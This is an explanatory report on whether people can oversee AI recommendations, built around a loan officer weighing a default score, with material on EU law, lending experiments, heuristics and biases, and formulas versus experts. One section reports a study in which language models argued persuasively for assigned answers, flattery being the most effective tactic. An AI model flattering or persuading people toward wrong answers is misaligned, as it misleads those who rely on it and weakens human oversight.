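# Human trust in AI recommendations and the argument that people are not rational decision-makers to begin with

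## AI recommendations and the appeal to human irrationality

An AI recommendation is an answer or action that an AI system proposes to a person, who then makes the final decision. Doctors get recommendations about scans, recruiters get them about job applicants, and anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot whether to accept an offer on a house. Researchers have found that people sometimes follow wrong recommendations and disregard correct ones.

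These findings worry anyone who counts on human judgement to keep AI in check. A common reply is that people are not rational decision-makers to begin with, meaning roughly that they don't make the best use of the information they have, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a standard that people fail. This reply contains three arguments with different conclusions.

### A loan officer and a score

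Suppose a bakery owner applies to a small-business lender for a $20,000 loan. The loan officer sees that an AI model estimates a 14% chance that the baker will default. The lender's usual limit is 10%, so the system recommends refusal, but the officer may still approve the loan. The officer has talked to the baker and knows that last year's late payments date from the months when roadworks closed the street.

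Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators, distinguishes between two lending errors in the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). A lender can approve a borrower who later defaults, or reject a qualified borrower. The lender will see the default in its accounts, but it usually won't discover the mistaken rejection because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

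*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese lender that has tried three arrangements. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers decided alone. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application with no human involved. The company then brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates (24% in its case) limited how far the model could offset high risk with a high rate, and partly because competition pushed the company towards a broader set of small businesses, about which the useful information is harder to quantify.

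Currently, the AI system draws on more than 20,000 variables to produce a report that recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigns the case to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer then decides and must explain the decision in writing.

The officers changed the terms that the AI system recommended. Across 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, the system recommended an average of about 127,000 yuan at 18.15% interest for just under 17 months. The officers granted about 162,000 yuan at 14.51% for almost 25 months. Chen and colleagues estimate that these changes raised the average profit on a loan from 12,109 to 13,153 yuan, but made the loan less valuable in about 43% of cases. Nobody lent on the AI's terms, so the profit under them is hypothetical,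 and the calculation assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often. Because the changes helped on average but not every time, an officer still has to judge when to depart from the recommendation.

### When a recommendation becomes a decision

In an automated decision, the system's output determines the outcome, as when the lender's software refuses the baker a loan based on the 14% figure and sends the letter. If the figure instead goes to an officer who can still approve the loan, it is a recommendation.

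This difference has consequences in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

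The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it doubtful that a lender does enough by involving an officer after the score is produced and before the letter is sent. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

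The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a credit agency's score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

The case involved two separate companies, so it does not directly settle what happens when the same lender produces the score and employs the loan officer. Still, the court focused on how much the score determines the result rather than on who formally decides. This is close to asking about reliance, or how often a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. If an officer never departs from the score, the AI's recommendations are in effect decisions, even if the officer formally has the final say.

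Lenders and regulators have their own reasons for wanting the officer there. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, describes the "human in the loop" (a person with a set role in an otherwise automated process) as an increasingly common regulatory tool. The person may be there to correct the system's recommendation or to help customers deal with it, and is also there so that somebody is accountable and liable.

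### A score and a conversation

The baker's 14% comes from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes or estimates how likely each class is. It gives the officer only one number, which leaves very little to argue with. The lender can check how accurate past scores were by comparing them with what borrowers repaid. Some systems supplement this number. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-risk assessment, combines the model's prediction with explanations, passages from the lending policy and financial analysis in a "decision-support package", and leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer.

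If the advice comes instead from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the officer can mention the roadworks and ask whether they change anything. The model will answer, give reasons and respond to further doubts, and it can do all this fluently even when its conclusion is wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) compared static hints with advice given in conversation. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, received advice on some of them, and could then change their answers. Some got a hint, a single line with the supposedly correct answer, while others exchanged messages with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the hints, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion.

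A bare hint differs somewhat from a credit score because it carries no probability, and students answering physics puzzles have less at stake than a loan officer. But the result is a reason to be careful when applying findings from one kind of study to the other. Much of the older research on machine advice used numbers or fixed text, and it may understate how much a conversation can influence someone.

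### Three arguments in one reply

Someone might object that officers rely on a score they cannot check, and that no one can tell the baker how the model arrived at 14%. Someone else might reply that people are not rational decision-makers to begin with. That reply could mean any of the following.

The performance argument is that loan officers should follow the AI model's score, even when they disagree with it, because the model judges borrowers better than they do. Fatigue, a vivid detail or a liking for the applicant can lead an officer to depart from the evidence.

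The officer does not respond rationally to the score either, and will accept some wrong scores and override some correct ones. The officer's review therefore gives the baker and the lender little protection against wrong scores.

**The double standard argument.** The officer cannot reveal how he or she really reached a decision, because the reasons people give afterwards often do not match the process that produced it. It is therefore wrong to demand a fuller account of the AI model than of the officer.

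This report introduces the labels "performance argument" and "oversight argument" for convenience, but philosophers already use the name "double standard argument". The best-known statement of that argument is in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, where Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems, whose actual decision process nobody can observe or follow, are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, accept the label but defend the double standard, at least for certain kinds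 of situation. A more everyday version of the argument appears in Young (2022), which reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues: judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision, so why should an algorithm?

"Not rational" means something different in each of the three arguments. In the performance argument, it means that the officer's decisions are worse than the model's. In the oversight argument, it means that the officer handles advice badly, which could be true of someone who is excellent at judging borrowers alone. In the double standard argument, it means that the officer doesn't know how the decision came about, and this could be true even if the officer is accurate and uses the score well.

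Evidence for one argument often does not support another. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) ran a randomized experiment in car lending and found that underwriting by algorithm brought 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than underwriting by people. This result is relevant to whether a loan officer should defer to an algorithm's score. It does not show whether the officer would notice a faulty score, and it has no bearing on what a lender owes an applicant who asks the reason for a decision.

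The arguments also have different practical consequences. A lender persuaded by the performance argument has a reason to discourage officers from overriding the model, or to do without officers altogether. A regulator persuaded only by the oversight argument might instead keep AI out of certain loans, reasoning that the promised human check does not work. And someone can believe that the lender owes no special explanation of its model but still think that officers should override it freely.

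### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had reached over one billion active users and more than two million businesses, as CTV News reported, and Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) followed in August. Many of these people want advice. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which most messages to ChatGPT asked for information or practical guidance, and 30% related to paid work. OpenAI also said in its announcement that "as people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply". This confidence is close to what researchers call trust, a willingness to depend on an adviser even though it may be wrong. AI models have also improved and now do better than most people on many tasks, which makes it more tempting to tell the loan officer to follow the score. It also makes the officer's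 check harder, because when a model draws on more knowledge than the officer has, the officer has fewer ways to notice its mistakes. Companies and legislators are now settling which decisions need a human to have the final say, and they can use "people are irrational anyway" to justify opposite rules.

### Two terms for reading the experiments

Much of the evidence on these arguments comes from experiments, and two terms come up often.

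A study is *preregistered* if the researchers record their hypotheses, sample size and main outcome before they collect the data. This is meant to stop them from choosing the outcome afterwards. Suppose a team measures twenty unrelated things about loan officers, and the AI score affects none of them. The usual significance threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the team has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. If it reports only that one, readers can't tell that it measured nineteen other outcomes.

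The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record plans for randomized trials, has an entry that closely matches the running example. The researchers planned to recruit 200 participants, including loan officers and underwriters, to decide on applications in two stages. They specified in advance that the main outcome would be whether the second-stage decision to approve or deny was correct. They later moved the start from April to May 2025, but the registry kept both versions, so anyone can see that the main outcome stayed the same.

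Preregistration also keeps failed predictions visible. Jones and colleagues registered eight hypotheses for their first experiment, each with two measures. They expected an assistant that had always been right to persuade people more than one that had been right half the time. The paper reports that this prediction held for the change in people's confidence, but that the difference in how often people adopted the assistant's answer was too uncertain to count as support.

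*Hedges' g* is a measure of how large a difference is. One study may count correct loan decisions and another may measure errors in reading X-rays, and the raw numbers cannot go on one scale. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

$$g = J \times \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

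Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the averages of the two groups, $s$ is their pooled standard deviation, and $J$ corrects for small samples. $J$ is slightly below 1 (about 0.98 with twenty people in each group) and has little effect in large studies.

If loan officers who see an AI score get 72 decisions in 100 right on average, officers without it get 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.2, which is small by convention. If the officers with the score got 75 right, g would be about 0.5, or medium. Even then, the two groups' results would overlap a lot. With normally distributed results, an officer picked at random from the better group would beat one picked from the other group about 64% of the time at a g of 0.5 and about 56% of the time at 0.2, compared with 50% if the groups did equally well. Over thousands of loans, a small g can still be worth a good deal of money. The sign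 of g depends on the order of subtraction. In this example, a negative g would mean that officers did worse with the score.

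## What it means to say that people are not rational

Suppose the loan officer overrides the AI system and lends the baker $20,000, and the baker defaults. The default alone doesn't make the decision irrational. A lender whose borrowers each have a 92% chance of repaying will lose money on about 8 loans in 100, and may still be right to make all 100. Calling the officer irrational requires a standard that the officer could have met when deciding.

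### Coherence, expected utility and success

One such standard is coherence, which means that a person's beliefs don't contradict logic or the laws of probability. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They rank several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second statement can't be more probable than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 70–80% of participants ranked it higher in a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler, which the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1996) describe.

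Coherence is no guarantee of being right. An officer who believes that 90% of bakers default and 10% repay is perfectly coherent.

Economists usually ask for more. In their classic account, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, summarise before proposing their own, a rational person also chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

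Here $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person takes action $a$, and $u(o)$ is how good that outcome is for the person. Suppose the lender earns $1,500 if the baker repays and loses $13,500 if the baker defaults. At the AI model's estimate of a 14% default risk, the loan is worth 0.86 × 1,500 − 0.14 × 13,500, or −$600, so refusing is better. If the officer has good reason to think that the roadworks caused the late payments and that the real risk is 8%, the loan is worth +$300, so approving is better. The recommendation and the override can both be rational because they rest on different information.

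We can also judge a way of deciding only by how well it works where people use it, whatever the reasoning behind it. A loan officer might refuse everyone who missed a payment in the past six months and approve everyone else. This rule ignores most of the file, which an ideal calculator of expected utility would never do, but it might still pick borrowers well. The performance argument (that people should follow the AI because it decides better) needs only this standard, so it applies equally whether an officer who loses money is incoherent, misinformed or tired.

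### Base-rate neglect

The best-known evidence of irrationality comes from research that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities with heuristics, simple rules that stand in for a harder calculation. One of these rules is to judge how likely someone is to be an engineer by how much the person resembles one. They wrote that such rules are generally "quite useful" but sometimes cause "severe and systematic errors".

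In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. One group believed the sketches came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other believed they came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave practically the same answers. Even a sketch with no relevant information led people to answer 50%, whereas without any sketch they correctly answered 70% or 30%.

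A medical problem shows the size of the error more clearly. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and 5% of healthy people test positive for it. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, how likely are they to have the disease?

Take 1,000 people. One has the disease and, if the test catches every case, tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, about 50 also test positive. That makes about 51 positive tests, only one of which belongs to a sick person, so the answer is about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

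$$P(\text{ill} \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid \text{ill})\,P(\text{ill})}{P(+ \mid \text{ill})\,P(\text{ill}) + P(+ \mid \text{healthy})\,P(\text{healthy})} = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

Casscells and colleagues gave this problem to 40 doctors and 20 fourth-year students from Harvard Medical School. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* that only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer. Almost half said 95%, which is the chance that a healthy person tests negative. They had left out the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

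As Cosmides and Tooby point out, the question omits the share of sick people the test catches. But the popular answer, 95%, is wrong whatever that share is. If the test caught only 80% of cases, the right answer would fall to 1.6%. For 95% to be correct, the doctor would have to think the person had a 49% chance of being ill before the test, but the question puts that chance at 0.1%.

People do not always ignore base rates. Tversky and Kahneman also describe a problem about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was Blue. The probability that it was Blue is 41%, but the typical answer is 80%. When the experimenters removed the witness, almost everyone correctly answered 15%. When they kept the witness but instead said that the two companies were equally large and that Green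 cabs caused 85% of the city's cab accidents, the median answer fell to 60%.

Tversky and Kahneman propose that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers at the Green company. A loan officer might likewise give more weight to a high default rate among bakeries if told that flour prices explain it, even though the rate is the same.

### Whether the wording is to blame

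Gerd Gigerenzer, the programme's most persistent critic, interprets these errors differently. He argues that heuristics suit particular environments and should be judged by how well they work where people use them, a view known as ecological rationality. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, recount an analogy from Gigerenzer's work with Ulrich Hoffrage. A calculator built for Arabic numerals will fail if someone enters Roman ones, though nothing is wrong with its arithmetic. Similarly, people learned about chance by counting events for most of history, so "a 5% false positive rate" may be the wrong kind of input for them.

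Cosmides and Tooby tested a version of this idea by giving the medical problem to Stanford students in groups of 25. With the original wording, 12% answered correctly and 56% said 95%. Another group read that 1 out of every 1,000 Americans has the disease and that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, and was asked how many of those who test positive are ill. In this group, 56% answered correctly. In a third group, which first had to work out the intermediate numbers, 76% answered correctly. Only one student across the two reworded groups answered 95%.

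The new wording differed from the old in six ways. For example, only the new wording stated how many cases the test catches. Cosmides and Tooby ran further experiments to separate the effects of these changes, and concluded that giving the information as frequencies and asking for the answer as a frequency mattered most.

Later research has confirmed the effect but suggests it is smaller than it first appeared. In a meta-analysis that Fenwick and colleagues cite, about 4% of people solve such problems when they are stated in probabilities and about 24% when they are stated in frequencies. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) examined why the others fail. Many participants converted the frequencies back into probabilities and then got stuck.

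Wording therefore explains part of the failure, and both camps have made some concessions. Gigerenzer (1991) credits the heuristics and biases programme with making judgement under uncertainty a central topic of psychology. Cosmides and Tooby claim only that at least one of the mind's mechanisms works on frequencies, and think others probably don't.

The ecological argument also poses a problem for anyone using it to defend loan officers. The officer works from a screen that shows "14%", the format people handle worst. If the officer misreads that figure, the fact that humans once learned about risk by counting does not help the baker. The lender could instead display "Of 100 past applicants with similar records, 14 defaulted", which gives the same information and encourages the officer to ask how many of those 100 had roadworks outside their shops.

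### Shortcuts that save time

Another defence is that finding the best decision takes too much time and effort. Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality, or decision-making under limits of time, information and computing power, which make shortcuts necessary. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Simon thought it rational to take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles may take the second, whose payoffs are all above $5, without looking at the remaining five. Simon grants that this person may miss the best gamble, but he disputes that a sensible person would always search for it.

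The term has since acquired another meaning. Researchers in Tversky and Kahneman's tradition also write of bounded rationality, but they often mean the list of biases, and Lieder and Griffiths complain that this use is rather loose because it leaves open which mental limits produce which error. Their own proposal, resource-rational analysis, is more exact. It looks for the heuristic $h$ with the best balance between the quality of its results and the cost of using it:

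$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost} \mid h] \big)$$

Suppose a thorough review of a loan file takes an officer two hours longer than a quick one, and the officer's time is worth $30 an hour, so the extra time costs $60. If the thorough review raises the expected profit on a loan by $40, the quick review is the rational choice, even though it produces more mistakes. If the thorough review raises the expected profit by $100, it is the rational choice.

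Some of the results do not fit the usual picture of people as hasty. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which participants made a series of quick visual judgements, such as whether more dots were moving left or right, and tried to earn as many points per second as possible. The participants gathered more information before deciding than was optimal for balancing speed and accuracy.

A theorist could excuse almost any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much time or mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths's method offers some protection against this, since the researcher has to specify how much time and effort thinking takes, derive a prediction and compare it with what people do. The researcher may also find that people fall well short of the prediction. Lieder and Griffiths concede that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are", and present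 the idea as a way to build models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging it.

The claim that people are not rational covers a lot of variation between individuals. If limited mental capacity explained most errors, more intelligent people should make far fewer of them. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which draws on studies by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and others, puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on various probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring these figures shows that intelligence statistically accounts for between 4% and 12% of the variation in performance. So capacity matters somewhat, as Simon's followers would expect, but plenty of clever people reason badly about probabilities. Training also seems to help. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people can learn to solve Bayesian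 problems in either format and retain the skill.

None of these defences weakens the performance argument much, because an officer can have excellent reasons for using a shortcut and still be less accurate than a model that doesn't need one.

### Experiments that left out the necessary information

The oversight argument is about how people handle AI recommendations, so it depends on a newer set of experiments. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) set out to measure a problem that many of these experiments have.

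They start from the rational benchmark, the expected result of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the participant and makes the best use of it. A participant can fall short of it in four ways, which a loan officer could illustrate:

- The officer starts with the wrong idea of how common defaults are.
- The officer misreads the information on the screen.
- The officer reads it correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about this borrower.
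- The officer judges the risk correctly and then picks the wrong action, perhaps because of a lapse in attention.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these. But the comparison makes sense only if the ideal decision-maker could have worked out the best answer from what the experimenters provided.

Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which participants decide whether to book flights after an AI model predicts whether each will be late. Participants lose the same amount for booking a late flight as for passing up a punctual one. The experimenters tell them that the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. As in the medical problem, the right decision depends on this missing rate. Suppose, to simplify, that the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "late" is right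 80% of the time, and the participant should follow it. If only 5% are late, the same prediction is right 17% of the time, and the participant should book the flight anyway. Even a perfectly rational participant would have to guess the rate the experimenters had in mind, so a wrong guess gives the experimenters no grounds for calling a participant biased.

To find out how common this is, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their framework applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of the 39 clearly gave participants enough information to have a fair chance of doing well, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. Another 25 gave too little information, and the remaining 4 reported too little detail to tell.

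This weakens claims of the form "participants over-relied on the AI because they are biased", but it doesn't show that the participants reasoned well. Other findings remain intact. If researchers randomly assign some people to receive AI recommendations and those people make more accurate decisions, the recommendations caused the improvement, as Hullman and colleagues accept. The cab problem is also unaffected, because it includes every number the calculation requires.

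The practical side of the oversight argument also partly holds. Outside the laboratory, a loan officer may never learn how often the model is wrong about small bakeries. Such an officer will let some bad scores through without being irrational, and a baker who is unjustifiably refused is no better protected than if the officer had been careless. But the remedy in this case is to supply the missing information, which is easier for a lender than changing how its staff think.

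### From human error to conclusions about AI

Even where the errors are real, it takes several further steps to get from them to a conclusion about AI.

People can make systematic errors in some conditions without being irrational in general. Tversky and Kahneman compare heuristics to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which makes them overestimate distances when visibility is poor. That error doesn't show that people can't judge distances. Problems like Linda's became famous because so many people get them wrong, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often people err in an ordinary working day. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people perform close to optimally under natural conditions, for instance in perception and in controlling their movements. Loan decisions may be harder than catching a ball, but finding out would require studying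 loan decisions.

*Skepticism and human reason* (Farrell, 2023) summarises an argument that the political scientist Henry Farrell developed with Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg. It builds on Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people evolved the ability to give reasons in order to justify themselves and persuade others. People are therefore bad at spotting flaws in their own arguments, but quite good at finding them in arguments they disagree with. A group of biased people can still reason well if its members have to answer each other's criticism.

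Lenders can use this. At the Chinese lender from the previous section, officers must explain their decisions in writing, and a colleague who disagreed could challenge the explanation. But this depends on the right conditions, and Farrell mentions some goodwill, as well as institutions that make it harder for people to cluster around shared misconceptions. An officer looking at a score alone has no one to argue with. A committee whose members all saw the same score before talking might not do much better if nobody is inclined to argue the other side.

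The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, to whom Farrell was responding, argues in a comment below Farrell's essay that pessimists about human reason rarely say what good reasoning would have been, and simply present what people do in a negative light. He thinks that behaviour which looks like bias often proves reasonable when compared with what a person with limited means should have done. Hullman and colleagues reached much the same criticism in a different way.

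The weakest step in the argument is the one from human error to AI reliability. Suppose loan officers misjudge one borrower in five. The AI model might misjudge one in twenty or two in five, and no fact about the officers alone can establish which. That requires comparing the model with the officers on the same kind of cases.

People also build the AI, test it and decide where to use it. If they are too irrational to judge a loan, it is odd to trust them, without further evidence, to judge a model that will decide thousands. Expertise does not fully solve this problem. Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and overestimated how well their results would replicate. The same habit would be harmful in someone testing a credit model. A model that is wrong in 10% of cases has about an 11% chance of making no more than two mistakes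 in a test of 50, which would make its error rate look like 4% or less. Farrell adds that experts and chief executives are as prone to bias as anyone else unless others hold them to account, and that rich and famous people often escape the criticism that would correct them.

The fallibility of an AI system's makers doesn't prove that the system is unreliable. People who make mistakes in arithmetic have built reliable calculators. A development team can test a model on a hundred thousand past loans, let outsiders repeat the test, and fix the errors they find. This is Farrell's group reasoning with better data. But any trust in the system has to come from those tests. The premise that people are irrational can't justify that trust, and if anything it is a reason to check the testing more carefully.

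### Human-like biases in language models

An AI system can also pick up human biases more directly. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted classic psychology experiments for language models. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, in some cases using human feedback.

One of their tests was for the certainty effect, an excessive preference for outcomes that are sure to happen. A model first chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. It then chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. Many people take the $4,000 gamble in the first case and the sure $3,000 in the second. Either choice is defensible by itself, since a cautious person may value certainty. The combination is not, at least under expected utility theory. If nothing has a utility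 of zero, choosing the $4,000 gamble in the first pair means that

$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$$

and multiplying both sides by four gives

$$0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000)$$

so the same person should also gamble in the second pair.

Itzhak and colleagues measured how much more often a model picked the lower prize when that prize was certain. The difference was zero for the original GPT-3, 24 percentage points for a version trained on instructions, and 67 points for a later version also trained on human feedback. For Mistral, an open model, it rose from 3 points to 29. The pattern was similar for belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true. For the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product changes the choice between two others, the pattern was much less regular, and some models moved in the opposite direction from people.

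These models date from 2023 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the figures are not evidence of how biased current models are. But they do show that training that makes a model more helpful can also make its choices more like the ones psychologists criticise in people. This would matter to the baker's lender even if the model were more accurate than its officers overall, because a recommendation will look right to an officer who shares the model's bias, and the officer is then unlikely to correct it.

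## Human performance as the benchmark for AI

If the AI model misjudges fewer borrowers than the loan officer does, it may seem obvious that the officer should follow it. This is the performance argument, and it needs two premises to reach its conclusion:

1. On this task, the AI makes fewer errors than the people who now decide.
2. People should follow whatever makes fewer errors.
3. So people should follow the AI.

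The first premise compares the AI with a human benchmark, the measured performance of people on the same task. This is an easier standard than the rational benchmark. A model that misjudges one borrower in six is far from ideal, but it is more accurate than loan officers who misjudge one in five. Researchers have been testing such claims for almost a century.

### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest comparison they know of between human judgement and mechanical prediction. In 1928, the sociologist Burgess studied the parole records of 3,000 offenders in Illinois. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They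 were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgements ("clinical" prediction) with the results of a fixed rule, such as an equation ("statistical" prediction). The rule did at least as well as the experts in every study except one that Meehl scored for the experts, and that one could be counted as a tie. In one of the studies, college counsellors predicted students' grades using an interview, personality tests and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's high school record did about as well for women and better for men.

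A later meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, published in full in 2000, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In each study, experts and a formula predicted the same cases, and the formula had no information that the experts lacked. Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the experts. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote in his 1996 preface that the experts' share was no more than 5%, though 8 out of 136 is nearly 6%.

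The experts rarely outperformed the formulas, but they matched them almost half the time. Grove and Meehl favor the formula in a tie because it usually costs less. A lender that wants a person to answer for each decision could reasonably favor the loan officer instead. But it would struggle to identify where officers are likely to outperform a formula, because the eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious feature in common. Experience and training also made little difference to how experts compared with the formulas.

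### Why crude formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined how crude a formula can be and still beat an expert. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results:

$$\text{prediction} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_k z_k$$

Each $z$ is one item, such as a test score, rescaled so that all items have the same average and spread. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan instead tried random weights, keeping only the direction, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They then tried equal weights. They also built models that imitated the judges, with weights derived from the judges' own predictions.

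The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows results for weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| What was predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
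| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges came last in every row, even behind random weights. Their figure in the bottom row is imprecise because it is based on only 23 students, but the other rows show the same pattern.

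Dawes attributes this to experts being good at knowing which information matters but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' own codings did predict survival. The formula therefore still depended on medical expertise and replaced only the last step, combining the codings into an overall rating.

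Dawes also describes a study in which Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80% correctly.

That is a difference of fewer than four firms, and Dawes chose the ratio after the results were known, so 80% may overstate its accuracy. The officers also couldn't talk to anyone, so they had no chance to learn about things a ratio wouldn't show, such as roadworks outside a bakery. Dawes claims only that formulas do better than experts when both use the same information and it can be coded. But in most of the 136 studies in the meta-analysis, the experts had more information than the formula and still usually failed to beat it.

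### Noise

In Dawes's table, the models of the judges did better than the judges themselves. This may be partly because people don't treat similar cases alike, while a model always applies the same weights. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a 2021 book about unwanted variation in judgements, which they call *noise*.

A company can measure noise with an audit, in which several employees independently judge the same cases. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes an audit in which about 50 insurance underwriters priced realistic cases. The auditors compared two underwriters at a time, dividing the difference between their prices by the average. Prices of $29,000 and $51,000, for example, differ by $22,000 and average $40,000, so the difference is 55%.

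Claims adjusters deciding how much to pay out differed by a median of 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Criminal judges vary a lot too. In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

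Noise doesn't cancel out when each person gets only one judge or one loan officer. If we measure error by squaring each miss and taking the average, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose each baker in a group has a 10% risk of default. One loan officer always estimates 4% and another always estimates 16%. Their estimates average 10%, so together they have no bias, but each is off by 6 points every time, which gives a mean squared error of 36. A model that predicts 13% for every baker is biased by 3 points, but its mean squared error is only 9, and its estimate for each baker is more accurate than either officer's.

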